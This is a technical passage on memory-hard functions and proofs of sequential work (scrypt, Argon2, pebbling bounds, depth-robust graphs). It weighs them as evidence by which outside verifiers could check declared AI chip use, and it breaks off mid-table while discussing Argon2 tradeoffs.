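# Memory-latency-bound proofs of sequential work as evidence of how an AI computation was run

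## What the verifier wants to know, and what a timed memory puzzle is

A memory-latency-bound proof of sequential work is cryptographic evidence that someone performed a long chain of memory reads, each of which had to wait for the previous one. Cryptographers developed the techniques behind it for other purposes, such as protecting passwords and running fair lotteries. AI governance researchers have recently begun to ask whether such proofs could help an outsider check how a company or state has used its AI chips.

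Suppose a data centre's operator declares that it trained a model for ninety days on 4,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI accelerator. The operator is the prover, and the outside body that has to judge the declaration is the verifier. The verifier could ask for the chips' own usage records, but the H100 has no sealed logging, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, and whoever controls the host (the ordinary server that drives the accelerator) can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the chip. Nvidia sells a Confidential Computing mode that shields work on the chip from the host, but researchers have broken it at low cost, and Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from what the mode is meant to protect against. In the hardest setting that Monfared and colleagues consider, the verifier therefore trusts neither host nor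 chip. It can still send the machine a problem, check the answer and time the response.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's job into two broad goals. Their framework covers computing on the scale of this example, with thousands of high-end chips running for months. The first goal is to confirm that declared uses comply with the rules, which requires confirming that the declared training or inference really happened as described. The second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses, either in data centres the verifier knows about or in hidden ones. A timed puzzle could provide evidence about whether a declaration is accurate and whether there is unexplained activity in a known data centre. It cannot find a hidden data centre, since the verifier needs a machine to send the puzzle to. Baker and colleagues also note that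 a prover with something to hide will target whichever goal the verifier checks least well, so checking one goal well does not make up for checking the other poorly.

None of this is ready for use. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They say the main difficulty is making credible claims about what rules a computation followed.

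### Five claims that are easy to confuse

A verifier who receives a correct answer to a timed memory puzzle might be tempted to conclude any of the following:

- the prover carried out a certain number of dependent steps;
- a certain amount of time passed;
- the prover kept a certain amount of memory occupied;
- the prover used a certain kind of hardware;
- the work done was this particular AI run.

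All five can be true together in an honest run, so they are easy to confuse, but in other cases one can be true without the others. A computer can perform a billion dependent steps in a few dozen bytes of memory, so the number of steps is no evidence of how much memory was used. It is also weak evidence of time, because a faster machine finishes the same number of steps sooner. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2019), in *Verifiable Delay Functions*, give an example from blockchains, where a long sequential computation might be used to show that one version of a ledger's history is older than a forged rival. They call this use fragile. An attacker with hardware ten times faster can make a forgery look older than the real history after computing for only a little more than one-tenth of the real history's age.

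Puzzle answers are even less direct evidence of the hardware and workload, because two different chips can return the same correct answer, and a machine can solve puzzles all day without training anything.

### Hash functions and chains of reads

The puzzles are built from hash functions. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one bit of the input gives an output that looks unrelated. Nobody knows how to predict the output without running the function.

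Cryptographers usually prove such puzzles secure by replacing the real hash function with a random oracle, an idealised function whose output on each new input is random and can't be known without querying it. They then put a real hash function back and assume that the security carries over. Chung, Ho and Sun (2020) acknowledge in *On the Hardness of Massively Parallel Computation* that this last step is a heuristic. Cryptographers have contrived schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function, though the heuristic has held up for natural schemes.

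The simplest sequential puzzle feeds a hash function its own output, over and over. Nobody can compute the thousandth value without the 999th, however many processors they own. Boneh and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that no one can do 2^40 rounds of SHA-256 (about a trillion) in seconds, even with specialised hardware. But checking the result means repeating the whole chain, which might take many hours on a personal computer. Later constructions can be checked with little computation.

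A timed memory puzzle also uses a large table in memory. Each step reads the table at an address that the previous step produced, a pattern programmers call pointer chasing. Engineers use pointer chasing to measure memory latency. For example, the latency test in *Architectural and System Implications of CXL-enabled Tiered Memory* (2025) follows a randomly linked list. The processor gets the next address only when the current read arrives, so it cannot fetch ahead, and a second processor would not help.

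Chung and colleagues turned that intuition into a theorem. In their function each step has the form

(next address, next state) = hash(step number, block at current address, current state)

and the chain runs for T steps over a table of fixed size. Suppose many machines cooperate, but each can hold only a limited fraction of the table. They may compute as much as they like on their own data and then exchange messages, in rounds. Chung and colleagues proved that the group needs almost as many rounds as there are steps, up to a factor of about the square of log T; with substantially fewer rounds it gets the right answer at most a third of the time. The number of machines hardly matters.

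A machine that stores half the table illustrates the argument. Each new address has an even chance of falling in that half, so the machine has about a one in a thousand chance of taking ten steps before it needs a block from elsewhere. This depends on the order being unpredictable. Chung and colleagues got a weaker bound for a simpler function that reads the blocks in a fixed order, because a machine can store the next stretch of blocks and run through it without fetching any others.

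The theorem leaves an important gap for a verifier because it counts rounds of communication, not seconds. A single machine with room for the whole table needs only one round, and how long that round takes depends on the hardware.

### Latency, bandwidth and the two kinds of chip

Memory latency is the time from requesting one item to receiving it. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a memory delivers per second when many requests overlap. Bandwidth equals the number of bytes in flight (requested but not yet received) divided by the latency, a relation known as Little's law.

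Manjunath and Ramachandra M (2026), in *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100*, measured both latency and bandwidth on the chip in the example. A dependent read from the H100's main memory took about 353 nanoseconds. Streaming reads, with many requests in flight, reached 91–94% of the advertised 3,350 gigabytes per second. If each read in a pointer chase fetches 64 bytes, one chain draws about 0.18 gigabytes per second, less than a ten-thousandth of what the memory can supply. To use the full bandwidth, the chip would need more than a megabyte in flight, or about 18,000 such reads at once. A prover can fill the memory system by running thousands of chains side by side, but this doesn't make any one chain finish sooner.

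GPUs such as the H100 are built for the overlapping case. A CPU has a modest number of general-purpose cores, whereas a GPU applies the same instruction to many pieces of data at once across thousands of simpler units. This design suits the large matrix multiplications that make up most of AI training and inference. To supply those units with data fast enough, AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and have a very wide connection to it. CPUs mostly use ordinary DRAM modules, currently of the DDR5 generation. Both store data in the same sort of cell, and HBM gets its extra bandwidth mainly from its wider connection.

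The cleanest comparison comes from Intel's Xeon Max, a CPU with both kinds of memory attached to the same cores. *Memory Profiling and Migration for Heterogeneous Memory Architectures* (2026) gives measurements for one 12-core section, which the table shows alongside those for the H100.

| Memory | Latency | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5, Xeon Max (12 cores) | 100.6 ns | 60.1 GB/s |
| HBM, Xeon Max (12 cores) | 123.7 ns | 189.6 GB/s |
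| HBM, H100 (whole chip) | about 353 ns | about 3,050–3,150 GB/s |

On the Xeon, HBM has three times the bandwidth of DDR5, but each read takes more than a fifth longer. Vaverka, Vysocky and Riha (2025) report similar results for that processor in *Heterogeneous Memory Pool Tuning*. They measured about 700 gigabytes per second for HBM and 200 for DDR5, with HBM's latency about 20% higher in a pointer chase. The latency penalty stayed roughly constant up to 48 active cores, because a pointer chase allows each core only one outstanding read. When the random addresses were available in advance and the program could issue the reads independently, HBM's bandwidth could make up for the higher latency.

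The H100 row needs more care, since different people measured a different kind of chip with different tools. *Octopus* (2025) puts a local DDR5 read on Intel's Xeon 6 at about 115 nanoseconds, so a dependent read on the H100 takes roughly three times as long as on a current server CPU. The memory cells explain only part of that difference. Even when the data sat in the H100's L2 cache, a small fast store on the chip, Manjunath and Ramachandra M measured about 145 nanoseconds, longer than the Xeon Max took to reach its DDR5. A puzzle meant to test main memory also needs a table too large for the cache. With a table under about 20 megabytes, every read came from L2, and the full 353 nanoseconds appeared only above 59 megabytes.

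### The timed memory puzzle and its relatives

Three older tools each cover part of what the verifier wants. Percival's *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions* introduced memory-hard functions to make guessing passwords with custom hardware expensive, so they address the claim about memory. Percival's slides on *scrypt* define such a function as one that uses close to the most storage possible for its running time.

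Proofs of sequential work address the claim about steps. A prover can convince the verifier only by making almost N hash computations one after another, and the verifier can check this far faster than the prover did the work. Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan introduced these proofs in 2013 for time-stamping and processor benchmarks, according to *Simple proofs of sequential work* (Cohen and Pietrzak, 2018). The version in that paper needs so little memory that it provides no evidence of memory use.

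Boneh and colleagues define a verifiable delay function as one that takes a set number of sequential steps to evaluate and has a single valid output that anyone can check quickly. It also shows that the steps were carried out, but its purpose is to impose a minimum delay. A lottery can use one, for example, so that nobody can work out the result while there is still time to rig it.

A timed memory puzzle tries to combine the sequential chain with the large memory. *PoSME* (Condrey, 2026) describes a recent design. The prover fills a one-gibibyte table from a seed. At each step, the prover makes eight reads one after another, hashing the result of each to get the next address, then overwrites one block and updates a running record with the result. Without the overwriting, a prover could discard blocks of the unchanging table and rebuild them when needed, though how much memory this saves and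 how much extra computation it takes depend on the function. At the end, the verifier checks a random sample of steps. If the verifier also picks a fresh seed and measures the time between sending it and receiving the answer, the proof becomes a timed test.

In Condrey's benchmarks, hashing took less than 3.5% of each step, so nearly all the time was spent waiting for memory. The absolute speeds are less settled. Condrey assumes 40–50 nanoseconds for a random DDR5 read, which is less than half the latency in the server measurements above, and a difference that large matters to a verifier who wants to convert steps into seconds. The assumed figure is close to the 35–40 nanoseconds that *Octopus* attributes to the memory chips alone in an attached memory device. Condrey also lists HBM as somewhat faster than DDR5 at random access, but it was slower in the Xeon Max measurements.

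The puzzle is weakest as evidence of which hardware was used. Condrey found GPUs 14 to 19 times slower at it than a consumer CPU, and presents that as a strength because it keeps specialised hardware from gaining an edge. But this is a problem for a verifier who wants to know whether 4,000 H100s were running, because a quick, correct answer suggests, if anything, that a CPU produced it. Monfared and colleagues treat outsourcing a task to other hardware as a central problem and favour tasks that suit GPUs, but they describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of use and not as proofs.

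Condrey's seed includes a task identifier, which stops a prover from using one table for several proofs. An operator could use the name of the declared training run as the identifier, but the proof would still give the verifier no evidence that the training took place.

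## Measure what it costs to compute with less memory

A correct answer to a memory puzzle looks the same whether the prover kept the whole table in memory or kept a tenth of it and recomputed the rest on demand. Before a verifier can treat the answer as evidence of memory use, it needs to know how much extra work the recomputation takes. Cryptographers have studied this question mainly for password hashing. They have developed several measures of the resources a computation uses, and a verifier could draw quite different conclusions from each.

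### From a function to a graph of labels

Take a function that reads its memory in a fixed order. It can be drawn as a graph in which each node stands for one intermediate value, the node's label, and an arrow from u to v means that computing v's label requires u's. Alwen, Blocki and Pietrzak (2017), in *Depth-Robust Graphs and Their Cumulative Memory Complexity*, use this rule:

label(v) = H(v, label(u₁), …, label(uₖ))

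H is the hash function, and u₁ to uₖ are the parents of v, meaning the nodes with arrows into it. A node without parents has the label H(v, x), where x is the input (for a verifier, the seed). The function outputs the last node's label. Designers keep the number of parents per node, or in-degree, small and constant, often two. A real hash function reads a long input piece by piece, so if a node had many parents, a prover could start hashing before it had all their labels, which the model doesn't account for.

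If H behaves like a random oracle, the only way to compute a label is to have all the parents' labels at hand and query H. The prover's remaining choice is which labels to keep. Theorists model that choice as a game, in which a pebble on a node means that the node's label is in memory. The rules are short:

- The graph starts with no pebbles on it.
- A player may put a pebble on a node if all its parents had pebbles at the end of the previous round. A node without parents can get a pebble at any time.
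- A player may remove any pebble at any time.
- The game ends when the last node gets a pebble.

The player can place at most one new pebble per round in the sequential game, but any number in the parallel game. The parallel game allows this because an attacker can put many cheap hashing cores on one chip.

A graph of six nodes shows the difference. Its nodes form a chain, 1→2→3→4→5→6, with two extra arrows, 1→5 and 2→6, so node 5 needs the labels of nodes 4 and 1, and node 6 needs those of nodes 5 and 2. The table lists which nodes have pebbles after each round, for three ways of playing.

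| Round | Keep old labels | Recompute, sequential | Recompute, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 1, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | | 1, 5 | |
| 8 | | 2, 5 | |
| 9 | | 6 | |

The player who keeps old labels finishes in six rounds but needs three pebbles at the peak. The sequential player who recomputes labels needs only two pebbles but takes nine rounds, because it has to rebuild node 1 twice and node 2 once. The parallel player starts again from node 1 in round 4 while continuing the main chain, so the old labels are ready just when the chain needs them. It needs two pebbles and six rounds, but computes two extra hashes. A verifier who only counted rounds could not distinguish this player from the one who kept the old labels.

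### Peak memory and memory over time

Write Pᵢ for the set of nodes with pebbles after round i, |Pᵢ| for its size, and t for the number of rounds. The two most common measures are:

space-time product = t × (the largest |Pᵢ|)

cumulative memory complexity = |P₁| + |P₂| + … + |Pₜ|

A graph's cost is the lowest cost of any way to pebble it. In the six-node example, the sequential player has a space-time product of 18 and a cumulative cost of 12 whether or not it recomputes, because the extra time cancels out the memory saved. The parallel player reduces both by a third, to 12 and 8.

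Percival's original definition of memory-hardness used the space-time product, which multiplies peak memory by the number of steps. This overstates the memory use of a function that needs a lot of memory only briefly. For example, a job of 100 steps that uses 100 units of memory in one step and 1 unit in each of the other 99 has a space-time product of 100 × 100 = 10,000, but the sum of the memory used at each step is only 100 + 99 = 199.

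Now suppose that an operator starts a new copy of the job at every step. Soon 100 copies are running. One is at its peak of 100 units of memory and the other 99 hold one unit each, so together they use 199 units, and one copy finishes at every step. A single copy running alone would tie up 100 units for 100 steps to produce one answer, so the operator gets 100 times as many answers in the same time with about twice the memory.

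This would matter to a verifier who sent one such puzzle to each of a hundred machines and concluded from a hundred correct answers that all their memories had been in use. If each machine had 100 units, the memory of two would have been enough, provided that the verifier allowed about twice the normal time. The cumulative measure avoids the problem because its value for k copies is exactly k times its value for one. Blocki, Harsha and colleagues, in *Data-Independent Memory Hard Functions*, cite an extreme theoretical case from Alwen and Serbinenko, a function of size N for which peak memory multiplied by time is about the same for √N inputs as for one.

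### What Alwen and Serbinenko proved

Alwen and Serbinenko (2015), in *High parallel complexity graphs and memory-hard functions*, introduced the cumulative measure and the parallel random oracle model, a model of computation in which they could prove lower bounds on that measure. Computation proceeds in rounds. The algorithm starts each round with a state, which is a string of bits. It can perform any computation before submitting a batch of queries to the random oracle, and the answers become part of the next state. Time is the number of rounds, and memory is the length of the state passed from each round to the next. The model doesn't count computation between queries or scratch memory used within a round. These allowances favour the prover, so a lower bound that holds despite them is stronger.

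A player in the pebbling game stores whole labels, but a prover in this model may compress them, combine them or store anything else. Alwen and Serbinenko showed that this freedom hardly helps for functions with a fixed graph. They take the log of hash queries from a finished computation and, for each label, put a pebble on its node from the round in which the oracle returned it until the prover last used it as an input before recomputing it. The result is almost certainly a legal pebbling, because the prover is very unlikely to guess a label without querying the oracle for it. During those rounds, the state must also contain enough information to recover every label that has a pebble. Labels are random strings of w bits, which can't be compressed, so a state that supports k pebbles needs roughly k × w bits. The cumulative memory complexity of any algorithm is therefore at least a constant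 times w times the cumulative pebbling complexity of the graph.

That reduces a question about all possible algorithms to a puzzle about graphs. Alwen and Serbinenko also constructed graphs of constant in-degree whose cumulative cost reaches n² divided by the tenth power of log n, where n is the number of nodes. The maximum for any graph is about n², because a straightforward evaluation takes n rounds and never holds more than n labels. The result was a theoretical breakthrough, but with a million nodes the tenth power of log n is about ten trillion, which is larger than n², so the bound guarantees nothing at practical sizes.

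A proof may also not cover how a function is implemented. The original reduction assumed that the function joins the parents' labels end to end and hashes the result. Practical functions such as Argon2i (a widely used password hash) first combine the labels with XOR, a bit-by-bit operation that merges two strings into one of the same length. Blocki and colleagues later proved a version of the reduction that covers this use of XOR.

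A verifier could conclude from such a bound that, except with tiny probability, whoever computed the answer used at least a certain total amount of memory, summed over rounds. This holds for a single run, not just on average over many. But the prover can still use more memory for fewer rounds or less memory for more rounds, and can keep the state in one chip or spread it over a hundred machines. As in Chung and colleagues' theorem, a round has no fixed length in seconds.

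### Why long paths make a function expensive

Depth-robustness makes cumulative cost high. A graph is (e, d)-depth-robust if deleting any e nodes still leaves a path of at least d nodes. A simple chain is not very depth-robust, since deleting every tenth node leaves only runs of nine. A graph in which every node has an arrow to every later node is ideal, because the remaining nodes always form a single path, but its in-degree is far too high to be useful.

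Alwen and colleagues proved that the cumulative cost of pebbling an (e, d)-depth-robust graph is greater than e × d, even for a parallel player. The proof is easier to follow with numbers. If someone claims to have pebbled a graph at a cumulative cost of 10,000, we can take a snapshot of the pebbles every 100 rounds. This series of snapshots can start at any of the first 100 rounds, and the 100 possible series together contain every round exactly once. Their sizes therefore add up to at most 10,000, so at least one series contains no more than 100 nodes in all. We then delete those nodes from the graph.

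No path of 100 nodes survives the deletion. In the round before the last node of such a path first got a pebble, the node preceding it must have had one. As we go back one round at a time, either the same node already had its pebble or the node before it did, so at least one node of the path had a pebble in each of 100 consecutive rounds. The series of snapshots includes one of those rounds, so at least one node of the path is among the deleted nodes. Deleting at most 100 nodes has therefore destroyed every path of 100 nodes. This is impossible if the graph is (100, 100)-depth-robust, so the claimed pebbling cannot exist.

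The converse roughly holds. In 2016 Alwen and Blocki described an efficient pebbling strategy for graphs that are not depth-robust. If deleting a small set of nodes leaves only short paths, a prover can keep the labels of that set, discard most of the others, and recompute any it needs in a few highly parallel rounds. Several popular password hashes, including versions of Argon2, have this weakness.

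Erdős, Graham and Szemerédi had already found very depth-robust graphs in the 1970s, for reasons unrelated to cryptography. Deleting a constant fraction of the n nodes in these graphs still leaves a path through a constant fraction of them, so the cumulative cost is of order n². But their in-degree grows with log n. Alwen, Blocki and Pietrzak reduced it to two by replacing each node with a short chain that takes in the incoming arrows one at a time. The resulting graphs have a cumulative cost of order n²/log n. This is nearly the highest possible for graphs of constant in-degree, because Alwen and Blocki's strategy can pebble any such graph at a cost of order n² × log log n / log n.

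The 1970s construction is random, so a designer gets a good graph with high probability instead of a certified one. *On Explicit Constructions of Extremely Depth Robust Graphs* (2021) lists several explicit alternatives, including one by Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, who needed depth-robust graphs for the first proofs of sequential work. (Other researchers use them to fill a machine's memory with data that the verifier can check.)

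The notation for all these bounds hides constants that matter a great deal to a verifier. DRSample, a practical function from 2017, has a proven cost of at least c × N²/log N. According to Blocki and colleagues, the proof works only with c at about 7 × 10⁻⁶, while a simple sequential strategy achieves roughly N²/log N. The true cost could therefore lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of more than 100,000. In practice, designers estimate it by trying every known attack. On that basis, Blocki and colleagues propose a modified function for which the best attack they found, with a 16-gigabyte table, still has a cost above N²/11. This result is encouraging, but an unknown attack could do better, so a verifier facing a state with its own cryptographers should not treat such a figure as a guarantee.

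### scrypt, and what maximal memory-hardness leaves open

The functions discussed so far are data-independent, meaning they read memory in the same order for every input. This protects passwords, because an eavesdropper who watches the memory traffic learns nothing about the password. A timed puzzle doesn't need this protection, because the verifier's seed isn't secret. It can therefore use a data-dependent function, in which the previous step determines each address. Such functions can reach a higher cumulative memory complexity.

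Percival's scrypt is the best-studied example. Its core first fills a table with a chain of hashes and then reads the table in an unpredictable order:

Xᵢ = H(Xᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n − 1

Sᵢ = H(Sᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Xⱼ), with j = Sᵢ₋₁ mod n, for i from 1 to n

Suppose a prover stores p of the n table entries, evenly spaced. The next entry it needs is on average n/(2p) hashes away from a stored one, so rebuilding it takes p units of memory for n/(2p) rounds. Memory multiplied by time is therefore n/2 per read for any p, or about n²/2 over n reads.

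Turning this into a proof took years. A prover may store things other than table entries, and it may drop entries once it knows which one comes next. The order really has to be unpredictable, too. Alwen and Serbinenko had shown that a prover who knows all the addresses in advance can evaluate scrypt at a cumulative cost of only about n^1.5, because it can keep just the entries it is about to need. Alwen, Chen and colleagues, in *Scrypt is Maximally Memory-Hard*, finally proved that, except with negligible probability, any algorithm in the parallel random oracle model has a cumulative cost of more than

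(1/25) × n² × (w − 4 log n) bits,

where w is the length of a hash output. They also found that Percival's own security analysis was incorrect.

"Maximally" here means up to a constant factor. With 256-bit hashes and n = 2²⁰, about a million, the theorem's lower bound is roughly 7n² bits. An honest prover fills the table and holds it to the end, which takes about 384n² bits, so the bound is a little under 2% of the honest figure. This is far tighter than the constants for DRSample.

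The larger problem for a verifier is that p cancelled out of the calculation. Blocki and Holman (2025), in *Data-Dependent Memory-Hard Functions*, point out that a prover can evaluate scrypt while storing any number of labels s, from two upwards, in a time of about n²/s. With n = 2²⁰, the full table takes 32 mebibytes and an honest evaluation takes about two million hashes. A prover with 32 kibibytes, about a thousandth of the table, would need about half a billion hashes, but its cumulative memory use would be no higher. Companies sell custom scrypt chips for mining cryptocurrencies such as Litecoin, despite Percival's aim of making custom hardware unattractive. Alwen and colleagues stress that memory-hardness doesn't guarantee that a prover uses much memory, because the prover can use less and take longer.

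The proof had to work directly in the parallel random oracle model because nobody has a general theorem that extends pebbling bounds to all algorithms for data-dependent functions. The obstacle is that a prover can store combinations of labels, such as the XOR of two labels, which takes only as much space as one. When either label becomes available again, the prover can use the XOR to recover the other without recomputing it. If requests are unpredictable, storing the XOR can therefore be better than storing just one of the labels.

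For about ten years the known gains from such tricks were small. The paper that introduced the idea reported a saving of a factor of 1.5. *Separating the Pebbling Model from the Random Oracle Model* (de Rezende, Engström and Reyzin, 2026) then separated the two models by a factor that grows as log n / log log n for a family of data-dependent functions. *When Pebbles Are Not Atomic* (Marszalik, 2026) showed that the gap can be polynomial. In its setting, a player prepares some stored data, then receives a random request. The measure is all the memory held while answering. Storing whole labels does no better, up to a constant factor, than storing every possible answer, but storing carefully chosen XORs lowers this total by a factor of roughly n^0.029.

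For a million nodes, n^0.029 is only about 1.5 before accounting for constants and logarithms, so this trick is no practical threat to a puzzle. But it rules out the assumption that pebbling bounds are always right to within a small factor. That assumption would have been most convenient for functions with unpredictable addresses, which a timed memory puzzle needs. The puzzle's designer therefore needs a direct proof like the one for scrypt.

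### Forcing the prover to hold memory for a long time

A verifier who cares about memory wants to rule out the prover with 32 kibibytes. Alwen, Blocki and Pietrzak proposed a suitable measure in *Sustained Space Complexity* (2017). They note that two algorithms can have the same cumulative memory use even if one runs 100 times as long with a hundredth of the memory. The two would run on very different hardware, because a smaller memory is both cheaper and quicker to reach. On a flat chip, the wires to a memory of size M are about √M long. *Static-Memory-Hard Functions, and Modeling the Cost of Space vs. Time*, by Dryja, Liu and Park, also questions whether a unit of space and a unit of time should be treated as interchangeable.

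The new measure sets a threshold s and counts rounds:

s-sustained space complexity = the number of rounds i in which |Pᵢ| ≥ s

If a prover can finish without ever using s memory, the number of steps that use at least s is zero, however long the computation takes. Alwen, Blocki and Pietrzak constructed a data-independent function that can be evaluated in n steps, but any parallel algorithm that evaluates it must hold memory of order n/log n for order n steps.

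No function can force the prover to hold memory of order n, because a 1977 result by Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant implies that the prover can evaluate it with memory of order n/log n in exponential time. In 2025 Ryan Williams proved that small circuits can be simulated with surprisingly little memory. Blocki and Holman note that, for a memory-hard function built from a real hash function, this means about √n labels, again in exponential time. These methods are too slow to help a prover in practice, since they could take longer than the age of the universe, but an absolute guarantee of memory use seems unattainable.

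Blocki and Holman therefore prove an either-or statement. Their function, DEGSample, has a fixed graph of N nodes followed by a chain of N random reads into it, each at an address that the previous label determines. They prove that any algorithm in the parallel random oracle model, except with negligible probability, does one of two things:

- it holds memory of order N for a number of rounds of order N;
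- it incurs a cumulative cost of order N^(2.5 − ε), where ε is an arbitrarily small constant.

An honest evaluation costs about N², so the penalty is close to √N if we ignore constants, or about a thousand for a function with a million nodes.

The argument considers how many labels the prover holds when it learns the address of each random read. If it holds many, that round counts towards the sustained memory. If it holds few, depth-robustness implies that, with a fixed probability, the requested node lies at the end of a long path of missing labels, which takes at least d rounds to rebuild. If the prover holds at least a moderate number of labels, a, throughout those rounds, its cumulative memory (labels held, summed over rounds) is at least a × d. If it drops below a at some point, a later random read is likely to hit a node whose ancestors take a lot of cumulative memory to rebuild. Blocki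 and Holman call this property of the graph ancestral robustness. In the pebbling game, the same argument gives a penalty of almost N³. The bound against all algorithms is weaker because what the prover keeps may depend on reads that are still to come, so the proof has to spread the cumulative memory used for rebuilding over many reads.

scrypt fails this test although its cumulative cost is maximal. Its fixed graph is a simple chain, which is not depth-robust, so a prover with two pebbles pays no penalty. Blocki and Holman also prove a bound for Argon2id, the recommended version of Argon2, with a lower level of sustained memory and a smaller penalty.

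### Matching the measure to the verifier's question

A verifier who wants to know what resources each answer took, when the prover may have computed thousands, should use cumulative memory complexity. The space-time product is suitable only if each run has its own memory that nothing else can use during the run. To check whether the prover kept a large memory occupied for most of the run, the verifier should use sustained space, in practice with an either-or bound like the one for DEGSample. Even then, the proof is evidence only of how much information was stored, not of whether it was in an accelerator's HBM or in ordinary server memory.

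None of these measures bounds elapsed time, because the minimum number of rounds depends on the longest chain of dependent steps. A thousand independent puzzles have a thousand times the cumulative cost of one, but a prover with enough hardware can solve them in parallel in the same number of rounds as one. A plain chain of a million hashes takes at least a million rounds, yet its cumulative cost is the lowest that a graph of that size can have.

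Cumulative cost does constrain time if the verifier has independent evidence of how much memory the prover could use, because the number of rounds is at least the cumulative cost divided by that limit. For scrypt with a million table entries, if the prover had at most 32 kibibytes, the proven bound implies at least 29 million rounds, about 14 times as many as an honest evaluation. If the limit is 32 mebibytes, enough for the whole table, the bound implies only about 29,000 rounds, far fewer than the two million that the chain of dependent hashes already requires. Taking 14 times as many rounds need not take 14 times as long, because a prover using a small, fast memory close to the processor may finish each round much sooner.

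## Check a specific function: Argon2 and its published tradeoffs

Argon2 won the Password Hashing Competition in 2015, and cryptographers have published attacks on it ever since, so it is a good case for asking what a verifier can conclude from a correct answer. The paper *Argon2* (Biryukov, Dinu and Khovratovich, 2015) explains the design and estimates what a prover gains by using less memory. *Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications* (Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues), known as RFC 9106, specifies the current version.

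### How Argon2 fills its memory

Argon2 works on blocks of 1,024 bytes. A prover computes it in five steps:

1. Hash the password, the salt (a random value that makes equal passwords give different results) and all the settings into a 64-byte starting value. In a verifier's test, a fresh seed would replace the password or the salt.
2. Arrange the memory as a grid of blocks with p rows, which the designers call lanes, and compute the first two blocks of each lane from the starting value.
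3. Fill the rest of each lane from left to right, making each new block out of the block before it and one other block.
4. If the settings ask for more than one pass, go over the grid again and XOR each new block with the old one in the same place.
5. XOR the last blocks of all the lanes together and hash the result. This gives the output, called the tag.

The third step follows the rule

new block = G(previous block, block at the chosen address),

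where G is a mixing function built from the hash function BLAKE2b. Because the settings go into the first hash, an answer computed with 64 mebibytes is useless to a prover who has to answer for 2 gibibytes.

Lanes let several processor cores share the work. Argon2 divides the grid into four vertical slices, and while the cores fill one slice, no lane may read what another lane is writing there. The cores can therefore fill the lanes in parallel and wait for each other only at the end of each slice. This shortens the chain of dependent steps to the number of blocks divided by the number of lanes, times the number of passes. With 2 gibibytes, four lanes and one pass, a prover computes 2,097,152 blocks, but only about 524,000 of them must be computed one after another.

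The indexing rule chooses the address from two 32-bit numbers, J₁ and J₂. J₂ selects the lane, and J₁ selects a place in the list W of blocks that the step may read, in order of age:

position = |W| × (1 − J₁² / 2⁶⁴)

Squaring J₁ favours recent blocks, so half of all reads fall in the newest quarter of the list. Early versions of Argon2 chose blocks uniformly. The designers tested several exponents against their own best attack and found that squaring greatly increased the computation needed to get by with very little memory. For a prover with a fifth of the memory, the extra computation rose from 16 times to 344 times the honest amount.

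The block size matters for a timed test. A processor waits a long time for the first bytes of a random read but fetches the next ones quickly, so Biryukov and colleagues chose large blocks to spread the wait over more data. In their benchmarks, one thread of an Intel laptop processor needed 1.3 cycles per byte, or about 1,300 cycles per block, while a single read from main memory took 100 cycles or somewhat more. Most of the time in each step is therefore spent mixing data, whereas in Condrey's puzzle it is spent waiting for memory. Argon2 is memory-hard, but memory latency does not set its speed, so a prover with faster mixing circuits could finish sooner.

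The designers tried to limit this advantage by adding multiplications to G, because multiplications are hard to speed up in custom hardware. But the shortest route through a block has only 12 multiplications, 12 XORs and 12 rotations, so a chip with enough parallel circuits could in principle finish a block much faster than a CPU core.

### Three variants and what they leak

The variants of Argon2 differ only in where J₁ and J₂ come from. Argon2d takes them from the first 64 bits of the previous block, so nobody knows an address until that block is ready. Argon2i computes them from a counter and public settings such as the pass and lane numbers, so the addresses are the same for every password. Argon2id uses the Argon2i rule for the first half of the first pass and the Argon2d rule after that.

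With Argon2i, a prover can work out the whole reading schedule before starting, so it knows when it will next need a block it has discarded and can have spare cores rebuild it in time. The prover can't plan ahead this way with Argon2d, because it learns which block it needs only when it has to read it. If that block is missing, the main computation has to wait for it to be rebuilt.

Argon2d's weakness is that the memory addresses it reads depend on the password. An attacker who shares the machine may be able to infer those addresses, for example from cache timing. The attacker can then start hashing a guess and abandon it as soon as its addresses differ from those observed. According to Blocki and colleagues, such a leak reduces the resources needed to test a guess against scrypt from order N² to order N. Argon2id is a compromise, because an attacker with leaked addresses still has to compute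 the data-independent half for each guess.

None of this matters when the seed is public, so Argon2d is the natural variant for a timed test. Alwen, Blocki and Harsha note in *Practical Graphs for Optimal Side-Channel Resistant Memory-Hard Functions* that designers generally prefer data-dependent functions such as scrypt or Argon2d when inputs are not sensitive, as in proof-of-work protocols.

The RFC's recommendations are for passwords, so they favour Argon2id, the only variant that every implementation must support. Biryukov and colleagues recommend Argon2id with 2 gibibytes of memory and one pass, or 64 mebibytes and three passes where memory is scarce, with four lanes in both cases. For cryptocurrency mining, which is closer to the verifier's case, they suggest Argon2d with 250 megabytes and two lanes, which takes about a tenth of a second on one 2 GHz core. All of these would take up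 only a small part of an AI accelerator's memory. A verifier could require far more, since the format allows almost 4 tebibytes, but the work grows in proportion to the memory.

### What a prover gains by keeping less

The designers estimated the cost of using less memory with what they call a ranking attack. The prover keeps blocks at regular intervals, along with those that would take the most work to rebuild. It discards the rest and rebuilds them from the kept blocks when needed. Rebuilding a block can branch, because each missing block depends on two others that may also be missing. Multiple cores can rebuild the branches at the same time, so the running time grows much more slowly than the total computation.

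The first three columns below give the designers' figures for one pass. The other two follow from them by arithmetic.

| Memory kept | Total computation | Running time | Memory × time | Average cores busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
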